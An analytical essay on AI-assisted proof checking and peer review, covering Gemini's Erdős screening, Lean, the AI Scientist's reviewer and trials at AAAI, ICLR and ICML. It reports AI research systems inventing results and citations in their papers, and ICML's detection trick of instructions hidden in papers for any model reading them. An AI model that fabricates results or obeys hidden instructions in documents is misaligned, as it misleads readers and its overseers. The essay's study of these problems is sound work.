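Thomas Bloom keeps an online database of the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used a system built on Google's Gemini to attempt 700 problems that the database listed as open. The system checked its own answers by reading the proofs, which were written in ordinary mathematical prose, and human experts graded the answers that passed.

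| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the model's check | 212 |
| Answers that experts could grade | 200 |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 |
| Correct as intended | 13 |

The check reduced the experts' reading by 70%. But of the answers they graded, 68.5% were wrong, 25% solved a problem that nobody had intended to pose, and 6.5% were the kind of answer the project was meant to find.

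The check could still have been useful despite these results. If all 488 answers that the model rejected were wrong, it let through 137 of 625 wrong answers, a miss rate of about 22%, leaving aside the 12 that experts couldn't grade. That is close to the 20% in the earlier worked examples, but 70% of the findings there were sound, whereas correct answers to open problems are rare. When almost all the answers entering a filter are wrong, missing one in five is enough to leave experts with mostly wrong answers to read.

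Of the 13 correct answers, eight matched solutions already in the literature and five seemed to be new. The team had first counted six new ones, but reclassified one as a rediscovery within a week of posting the paper. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, puts the number at four. Judging whether a proof is new can take longer than judging whether it is correct, because an earlier solution may be somewhere unexpected. Liu mentions another Erdős problem, number 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro appeared to settle in January 2026. The problem had already been a question in the 2012 selection test for China's team at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

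Much less is known about the 488 answers that the check discarded. Feng and colleagues grade only the answers that passed, so their counts can't be used to estimate how many correct proofs the model rejected. They do list problems that other models solved but that aren't among their own results. Gemini may have failed to find a correct answer to these problems, or may have found one and then rejected it. Someone would have to read the discarded answers to find out which.

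A wrong rejection did less damage here than it could at a conference, because the problem stays in the database, where another mathematician or model can try it again. At Agents4Science, authors chose their own questions, so a rejected paper could contain a question that nobody else was asking.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Since that screening, mathematicians have come to rely much more on proof assistants such as Lean. The proof is written in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A model reviewer can accept a false proof, but the kernel accepts only steps that follow from the rules.

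If the Erdős screening had required a proof checked in Lean for every answer, the 137 wrong ones would have failed, and experts would have had 63 to read instead of 200. But 50 of those 63 would still have answered the wrong question if their formal statements had contained the same misreadings, and eight more would have repeated known results. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *From Solvers to Research* that a checked proof establishes that a particular formal statement follows from the assumptions, but not that the statement captures the intended problem or that the result is new or important.

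Misstated problems are a particular danger because they may be easier to prove. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test built on conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, warns that some of its formal statements are probably wrong and that those are likely to be easier to resolve. Suppose 25 of 500 formal statements are wrong, and a system can prove 40% of the wrong ones but only 5% of the others. It will prove 10 wrong statements and about 24 correct ones, so about 29% of its proofs will be of wrong statements, even though only 5% of the statements in the test are wrong. The same effect may explain why four-fifths of Gemini's technically correct answers to the Erdős problems missed the intended question.

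Experts can guard against this by reading the formal statements, which are usually far shorter than the proofs. *OEIS Open* describes an earlier project on the same encyclopedia in which people reviewed all 44 conjectures that the system resolved and found none misstated.

That project also had an earlier filter, in which Gemini selected 500 of 2,649 open conjectures as non-trivial, interesting and suitable for automated proof. The project did not attempt the other 2,149. Lean could guarantee the proofs, but not that Gemini had chosen the right questions. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a mathematician instead selected 68 open Erdős problems for their interest, and Lean checks the solutions.

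Lean now checks proofs that no referee could read in full. According to Liu, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. He released it in Lean with only a short explanatory note, and it was reportedly about 17 million lines long. Nobody has to judge each step of such a proof, but people who want to understand or build on it still need someone to explain how it works.

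OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow came with about 230,000 lines of Lean code. Mathematicians still disagreed about who deserved credit and whether the formal statement faithfully expressed the original problem.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that checking proofs has become easy but settling what a result amounts to has not. It contrasts two releases by OpenAI. In May, a model disproved a famous Erdős conjecture about distances between points, and a group of mathematicians soon published a short version that they had checked and digested. In August, OpenAI released results on ten problems at once, and a public argument followed. In place of the missing experts, some participants asked language models which side was right and settled the argument to their own satisfaction.

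Many model-written proofs are also still released without a machine check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, about half of them unverified. Liu reports that within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. OSVerify, a checking system that Liu helped develop, examined 11 of the company's preprints and found that each contained mistakes the internal model had missed.

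In OSVerify, one agent suggests possible errors and another tests whether each is real. In another of Liu's cases, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's coding agent Codex found no error in a number theory manuscript over 12 rounds of review. OSVerify found one, although it ran on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This looks like a blind spot shared by models from two developers and exposed by a different method of checking. Liu picked these cases to show what the system can do, so they don't indicate how often it succeeds.

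The shortage of readers extends beyond pure mathematics. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, let groups of agents work for weeks on optimisation theory and physical science, with a fresh agent reviewing every result. The agents produced more than the two researchers could check, and the researchers estimate that a full review would take months. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, and Lean or a similar program has confirmed some of the results. They also released the agents' unedited output, so others can read the papers the two never check.

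### The AI Scientist's reviewer

Experimental papers have no equivalent of Lean, so an automated research system may depend on a model reviewer to tell good work from bad. The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities, depends on one. It proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments, writes the papers and then reviews them.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) built the first version of the reviewer in *The AI Scientist* from GPT-4o. The model wrote five reviews of a paper and then combined them, acting as an area chair. To calibrate the reviewer, the team compared its decisions with ICLR's on 500 submissions from 2022. The model's own decisions were far too harsh, rejecting 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted. The team instead accepted any paper that the model scored at least 6, roughly the average score of accepted papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was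 too lenient, accepting 95% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, so the team had to set its threshold at 8.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version on papers from before and after its training cutoff. The last row of the table comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, with one committee's decisions used as the standard for the other's.

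| Reviewer and test papers | Accepted papers it rejected | Rejected papers it accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 version, ICLR 2022 | 39% | 31% | 65% |
| 2026 version, ICLR 2017–2024 | 17% | 45% | 69% |
| 2026 version, ICLR 2025 | 17% | 52% | 66% |
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 52% | 17% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. By this measure the models match the human committee, but they make different mistakes. The 2026 version rejects far fewer good papers than the committee did, but accepts three times as many weak ones.

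Lu and colleagues also call the first version's F1 score of 0.57 "superhuman", compared with 0.49 for the committee. F1 combines a reviewer's precision with the share of accepted papers it finds, and a reviewer that hardly discriminates between papers can still score high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.55 while accepting nearly everything.

As a filter, the 2026 version would save experts only a modest amount of work. ICLR had accepted 44% of the 2025 papers in the test. Out of every 100, the reviewer would pass about 66, and ICLR had accepted 56% of those. Experts would read a third fewer papers but would never see seven or eight that ICLR had accepted.

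All these error rates were measured on conference submissions, but the reviewer's main job is to score papers by the AI Scientist. In the 2024 design, its scores help select which ideas enter an archive that the system builds on, and the system can use those scores when it generates new ideas. A score that is too low can therefore end a line of research as well as keep a paper from readers. Before any paper is written, the system also rates its own ideas for interest, novelty and feasibility, and discards any that seem too close to published work.

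In the 2026 study, Yamada and colleagues used the scores to compare versions of the system. They found that newer models and more computing time led to higher-scoring papers, and concluded that the papers had improved. The papers may well have improved, but scores would also rise if newer models wrote more in the style that the reviewer rates highly, as the studies of preference for similar models suggest they might.

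People, not the automated reviewer, chose the three manuscripts that outside experts read for an ICLR workshop. They checked that the idea suited the topic, the code worked and the formatting was correct. The workshop's human reviewers gave one manuscript an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team's own researchers thought that none was good enough for the main conference. Three hand-picked papers can't show whether the automated scores were accurate for the hundreds that the system can write in a week.

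The first version of the reviewer also read only the text of a paper, which left it open to the same errors as the reviewers at Agents4Science. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found fabrications in 13 of 30 papers by the AI Scientist. *FARS* (2026) describes a later system whose developers had qualified people review its papers and checked the papers against the underlying files, reasoning that current automated reviewers aren't designed to detect invented citations, unverifiable results or methods that differ from the code. The coding agent found fabrications in 3 of the 30 FARS papers it examined.

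### Auditing a discarded set

To audit the Agents4Science models' rejections, experts would have to read many of the 174 papers the models turned away. If the organisers drew 30 of them at random and experts found none worth an expert's attention, that would be encouraging, but the other 144 could still include a good many worthy papers.

If the 174 include W worthy papers, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

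(144/174) × (143/173) × (142/172) × …

with one factor for each worthy paper. For W = 15, the product is 5.1%, and for W = 16 it is 4.2%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the audit therefore rules out 16 or more worthy papers, but it can't rule out 15. The conference accepted 48 papers. If those were all worthy and 15 others remained in the discarded set, the filter would have lost almost a quarter of the worthy papers and still had a clean audit.

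This calculation assumes that an expert always recognises a worthy paper, which is optimistic given that the NeurIPS committees rejected about half of each other's choices. If an expert recognises a worthy paper only half the time, roughly 30 worthy papers could remain after the same clean result. Having two or three experts read each sampled paper would help, but it would require more reading.

A larger sample narrows the range slowly. To rule out five or more worthy papers among the 174, experts would have to read 78 and find none. That is about as many papers as the filter sent them. To rule out even one, they would have to read 166 and find none.

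The organisers could sample more heavily where good papers are more likely, such as just below the pass mark or among papers on which the models disagreed. The models' stated confidence wouldn't help them choose, because every AI review gave the highest possible confidence, according to the blog post on the conference, whose figures come from a model's analysis of the public data. Sampling this way would find more good papers, but to make an estimate for the whole set, the organisers would also need to draw some papers at random from every group, including those that all three models rated poorly. The experts shouldn't know which papers the filter had rejected, so the organisers would need to mix the sample with papers that passed.

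The operator of a filter that runs every year could spread the auditing over several years. If there were no worthy papers in three audits of 30 discarded papers each, the upper limit on the share of discarded papers that are worthy would fall from about 9% after the first audit to about 3% after the third. The operator can combine the audits only if the filter and the kind of papers stay much the same, and would have to start the count again after switching to a new model.

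## Field trials of model reviews used beside human ones

When a conference adds model reviews but keeps its human reviewers, people still read every paper that reaches review, so there are no filtered-out papers to audit. Such trials can show whether model reviews change what people notice and decide, but not how many good papers a filter would lose. That influence on people also matters for a filter if the experts who read the papers it passes see its criticisms.

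### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI-26 was the first major conference to try this on all its papers. The organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one review clearly labelled as AI-written, alongside at least two human reviews. Biswas and colleagues, who built the system, report that it produced all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper. The system used the five-stage process described earlier, and people inspected its output for the first 30% of papers before letting it finish the rest.

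The AI review contained no score, but it could still affect a paper's chances. Senior committee members could consult it when deciding which papers advanced to the second phase, and only authors whose papers advanced could reply to it. AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* says that human reviewers could read the reply, but the system did not update its review in response. In the second phase, senior members also received an AI summary of the reviews and discussion.

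Authors and committee members could then rate individual reviews in a survey by marking their agreement with a series of statements on a scale from −2 to 2. Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 were about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61), and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54) and the research design (0.49). The human reviews did better on the other three, as respondents thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues more (by 0.38 points), contained more technical errors of their own (0.22) and made more wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

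Participation was voluntary, and few people took part. Authors submitted only 575 ratings of AI reviews, so at most one paper in 40 had its AI review rated by an author. The mix of raters also differed, with authors supplying 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors judge every review of their own work more harshly than committee members do, this difference in mix alone would make the human reviews look worse. Biswas and colleagues also found that committee members favoured the AI reviews less strongly than authors did.

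Of the committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, but 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper, so many of the extra concerns must have seemed too minor to matter or have reached people who had already made up their minds. A filter that counts such concerns against a paper will penalize it for points that a human reader could set aside.

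The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), James Zou, who worked on both Agents4Science and the ICLR trial described below, similarly considers models best at finding inconsistencies that anyone can check and weaker at judging novelty and significance.

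Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews affected decisions. The AI reviews also had no scores, so nobody can work out directly which papers a filter based on this system would have discarded. This was a missed opportunity, because the conference could have compared such scores with human reviews of all 22,977 papers.

### What a preference survey cannot show

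Suppose a paper has five serious flaws, of which the AI review reports two and the human review reports one. The author may reasonably prefer the AI review, but at least two flaws remain unreported. The author's rating would be the same if 20 flaws were unreported, because people can rate only what a review contains and what they already know it left out. Even the 49.4% figure covers only omissions that the respondents could recognise, so it excludes flaws that both they and the model missed.

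Authors are also badly placed to judge omissions in reviews of their own work, since they would probably have fixed any serious flaw they knew about. And if human reviewers catch very few flaws, a preference for AI reviews would be weak evidence that AI reviews catch many. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, mention an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted.

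Biswas and colleagues therefore also tested their system on 783 errors, which they had a model insert one at a time into papers accepted by the previous year's conference. The table gives the share of errors that a model found from a single request, the share that the relevant stage of the system found, and the share that appeared in the system's final review.

| Kind of error | Single request | Relevant stage | Final review |
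|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 61% | 64% |

Dividing the work into stages clearly helped, but the final reviews still missed 283 of the 783 errors. The system did worst on errors of significance, such as misplacing the work among earlier research, which fits the complaints in the survey. It had detected some of these errors but left them out of the final review. The results give detection rates but no count of false alarms. No human reviewers took the same test, so the results don't show whether respondents were right to think the AI reviews were better at finding technical errors.

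### Model feedback on human reviews

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which a model commented on reviews instead of papers. The trial covered 44,831 reviews and randomly made none, half or all of each paper's reviews eligible for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 could send private suggestions, which the reviewer was free to ignore. It sent feedback on 18,946 reviews, at about 50 cents each.

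The system's suggestions concerned vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Most asked reviewers to be more specific. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama. The system pointed out that a table in the paper gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. The system seldom corrected misunderstandings like this, because the mistake had to be certain and the system had to quote the passage that proved it.

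Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Those who revised after feedback added an average of 80 words. That figure overstates the effect of the feedback, since reviewers who chose to revise may have been more conscientious. In the randomised comparison, which includes everyone selected for feedback, the increase was only 14 words.

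Two researchers compared 100 of the revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. In each of these 100 cases, the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the model's suggestions. Across all the reviews, reviewers adopted about 18% of the suggestions, according to a count by the same model.

The feedback also lengthened authors' replies by 6% and reviewers' answers to those replies by 5.5%. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

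Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to improve criticisms a reviewer had already made, not to suggest new ones, so a flaw the reviewer had missed would usually stay missed. Using a model this way carries little risk of suppressing good work, but it also does little to catch bad work.

### Whether model assistance changes decisions

Many reviewers use models without any official system. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied how this affected ICLR 2024. They ran its 28,028 reviews through GPTZero, which detects machine-written text, and used reviews from before ChatGPT to correct for false positives. They found that at least 15.8% of the reviews were written with a model's help, and that about half of the papers received at least one such review.

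Scores in model-assisted reviews averaged 0.14 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than scores in human reviews of the same paper. To see whether this affected acceptance, the team paired each paper that had exactly one model-assisted review with a similar paper that had none. The papers in a pair had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores matched. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and a model-assisted score of 8 could be paired with one that had human scores of 5, 6 and 7.

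Papers with a model-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, whose other scores averaged at least 5 but less than 6, the difference was 4.9 points. The matching makes the papers comparable but doesn't account for differences between reviewers. People who use a model may be less experienced or more lenient, and might have given higher scores even without it. Sharma and colleagues also found that reviewers who used models were more lenient towards weak papers in general.

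The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) dealt with this problem by randomly assigning the review policy for some papers. One policy banned all use of language models in reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 29.4% of papers. The organisers switched a random tenth of the remaining 16,877 papers to the ban and left the rest under the permissive policy.

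Kim, Deng and colleagues found almost no difference in acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers switched to the ban and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews of papers under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. The area chairs rated these reviews slightly higher for quality, but adjusting for length roughly halved this advantage.

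A second comparison used 940 papers that each had some reviewers randomly assigned to one policy and some to the other. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 5.5% longer, but the quality ratings didn't differ. Scores differed by 0.002 points, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

The trial tested rules about using models rather than the use itself, and many reviewers broke them. In a later anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers under the ban, telling any model that read the file to put two particular phrases in its output. They caught 398 reviewers this way and rejected 497 papers those reviewers had submitted. This method could catch only reviewers who gave a model the file and kept the phrases in their review.

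Reviewers who broke the ban on models make any effect of the models harder to detect. A text detector classed 48.2% of a sample of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. By that measure, the policy changed only about 13 reviews in every 100. If using a model had raised the score in each of those 13 reviews by a quarter of a point, the overall average would have risen by about 0.03 points, well within the margin of error.

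The acceptance rates are harder to reconcile with the ICLR 2024 result. In the comparison of whole papers, the detector's figures imply that the permissive policy added about 0.8 model-assisted reviews per paper. If each of those reviews raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 points, the acceptance rate under that policy should have been about 2.5 points higher. It was half a point lower, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

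So the effect at ICLR 2024 may have come partly from the kind of reviewer who used a model. But the models had also changed by 2026, and a model has less influence when a reviewer uses it to polish text than when it writes the review and chooses the score. Neither study shows what would happen if models did the judging, which the permissive policy forbade.

### When reviewers raise the same problems

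Average scores can stay the same while reviewers' criticisms become more alike. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, looked for this in about 299,000 ICLR reviews and in reviews from other conferences and journals. GPT-6 Luna, a language model, listed the problems each review raised, then grouped those shared by different reviews of the same paper. Gusev measured critique overlap as the number of problems two reviews share, divided by the number in the review that lists fewer. If two reviews list five and eight problems and share one, the overlap is 20%.

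| ICLR reviews | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critique overlap between two reviews | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Different problems in three reviews | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| New problems added by the third review | 6.12 | 5.46 |
| Reviews flagged as containing model-written text | 44.6% | 62.7% |

The overlap nearly doubled, but the number of new problems from a third review fell by only 11%. About three-quarters of its criticisms were still new. The loss is modest so far, but the overlap can also mislead area chairs. An area chair who sees the same problem in two reviews is likely to take the second as independent confirmation, even if both reviewers got the point from similar models. This weakness is greater in panels made up entirely of models, because their errors are correlated.

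To find out whether models were involved, Gusev compared reviews of the same paper, because some papers have one glaring flaw that everyone mentions and comparing different papers could mislead. Two reviews that the detector MELD had flagged as containing model-written text overlapped more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. The gap was 3.0 percentage points at ICLR in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points in 2026–2027, and it was 5.4 points across five groups of journals.

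Similar wording might make two reviews look more alike than they are. To test this, Gusev had a model rewrite pairs of human reviews of 600 papers from before ChatGPT while keeping the reviews' content. Polishing the language raised the overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting each review from an outline raised it by 0.9, so style can explain only a small part of the gap.

Another possibility is that MELD flags people who make common criticisms, whether or not they use a model. To check, Gusev took reviews from 2020 to 2023 and treated the 45% with the highest MELD scores as flagged. These reviews overlapped 3.3 points less than the others in 2020, no more in 2021 and 2022, and a negligible 0.2 points more in 2023. A second detector, GigaCheck, also found a gap in recent ICLR reviews.

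These checks make it likely that model-assisted reviews do repeat each other more, but they don't prove that the models cause the repetition. Reviewers who rely on models may be more rushed or know less about the topic, and might have made the same obvious points anyway. MELD also flags about 40% of human reviews that a model has only polished, so a flag doesn't show that a model supplied the criticisms.

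The jump between 2026 and 2027 is even harder to explain, because overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Gusev calculates that if overlap had risen by that much for all pairs, the total would have gone up by 3.7 points instead of 9.3. Some of the unflagged reviewers may have used models without leaving a trace in the text. The two detectors also give conflicting results on whether model use increased, since GigaCheck flagged 16.5% of ICLR reviews in 2026 and 16.8% in 2027.

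ICLR also changed its review form for 2027, replacing the sections for strengths and weaknesses with sections for "critical" ones. Reviewers who have to pick out the critical problems may choose the same ones more often, whether or not they use a model. The new form might explain part of the rise, but it can't explain the gap between flagged and unflagged reviews of the same paper, because all of that paper's reviewers used the same form.

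The measurements also depend on models. Three other models repeated the whole analysis on a sample, and all found a large rise from 2026 to 2027, between 7.9 and 9.6 points. But people checked only the lists of problems, not whether the problems grouped together were the same, so the models could all make the same matching errors.

The ICML trial could provide better evidence of whether permission to use models makes reviewers repeat each other. Overlap in reviews of accepted ICML papers rose from 8.4% in 2025 to 11.6% in 2026, but the public records don't show which policy each reviewer was under. The organisers have that information and could compare the overlap among reviewers randomly assigned to each policy.

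### Who can reject a paper

The journal *NEJM AI* gives models a larger part in its decisions. According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, its editor-in-chief announced that the journal would be able to decide on papers within seven days by considering the opinions of an associate editor, ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5. For now, a human expert compares their own opinion with the models'. Scalene (2025), a newsletter about peer review, says the fast process is for selected papers and that the journal has published the prompts and the models' responses.

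Isaac Kohane, the editor-in-chief, predicts in *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing* that AI will write better reviews than most current reviewers do. Even if he is right, the two models can both make the same mistake and outnumber the associate editor. Publishing the models' responses lets outsiders look for such mistakes, though mainly in papers the journal has accepted.

CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, uses models before peer review starts to reduce the load on reviewers. It received 6,730 complete submissions for its 2026 meeting. In August 2025, CHI 2026 announced an "Assisted Desk Reject" step, in which human chairs could reject weak papers without sending them to reviewers. For the next meeting, the organisers planned to give the chairs an AI report on each paper.

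CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process* describes a tool that would assess each paper's originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity. If the assessment suggested rejection, an associate chair would read the paper and the report and form their own judgment, and two more senior chairs would have to confirm a rejection. Crichton (2026) reacted with surprise on Mastodon on 27 August, describing a process in which chairs would read AI summaries in order to reject 40–50% of submissions. Under the conference's own description, the chair would also read the paper.

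Two days later, Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, wrote that no AI system decides whether a paper is accepted. They also listed the AI report as "not used in CHI 2027 peer review", although the description of the process still includes it. Other tools remain, including one that flags papers for possible rejection for problems such as missing sections or the wrong format. Chairs check the flagged papers.

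| Venue | What the model may do | Who decides | Can a paper be rejected with no human check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-26 | Write one review without a score, and summarise the discussion | Committee members and chairs | No |
| *NEJM AI*, fast process | Give two of the three opinions | Editors | No |
| CHI 2027 | Flag papers for early rejection, and suggest reviewers | Chairs | No |

Under the CHI plan for AI reports, an associate chair would have read any paper the model rated low before it was rejected, and papers the model rated high would have gone to reviewers. A person would therefore have seen every paper the model misjudged. Agents4Science instead gave experts only the papers that the models scored highly. The CHI plan would have saved less work, because chairs would have had to read every paper the model recommended rejecting, but they could have caught good papers that it had rated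 too low.

This protection depends on chairs being willing to overrule the report. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that having a human in the loop isn't enough by itself, and that it must be clear what people should do when they disagree with the tool. At AAAI-26, few committee members said that the AI review had changed their evaluation, which suggests that people don't simply defer to a model. But those AI reviews made no recommendation, and the papers also had human reviews. A chair at CHI would have started with a report that suggested rejection, and would have had no other reviews to compare it with.
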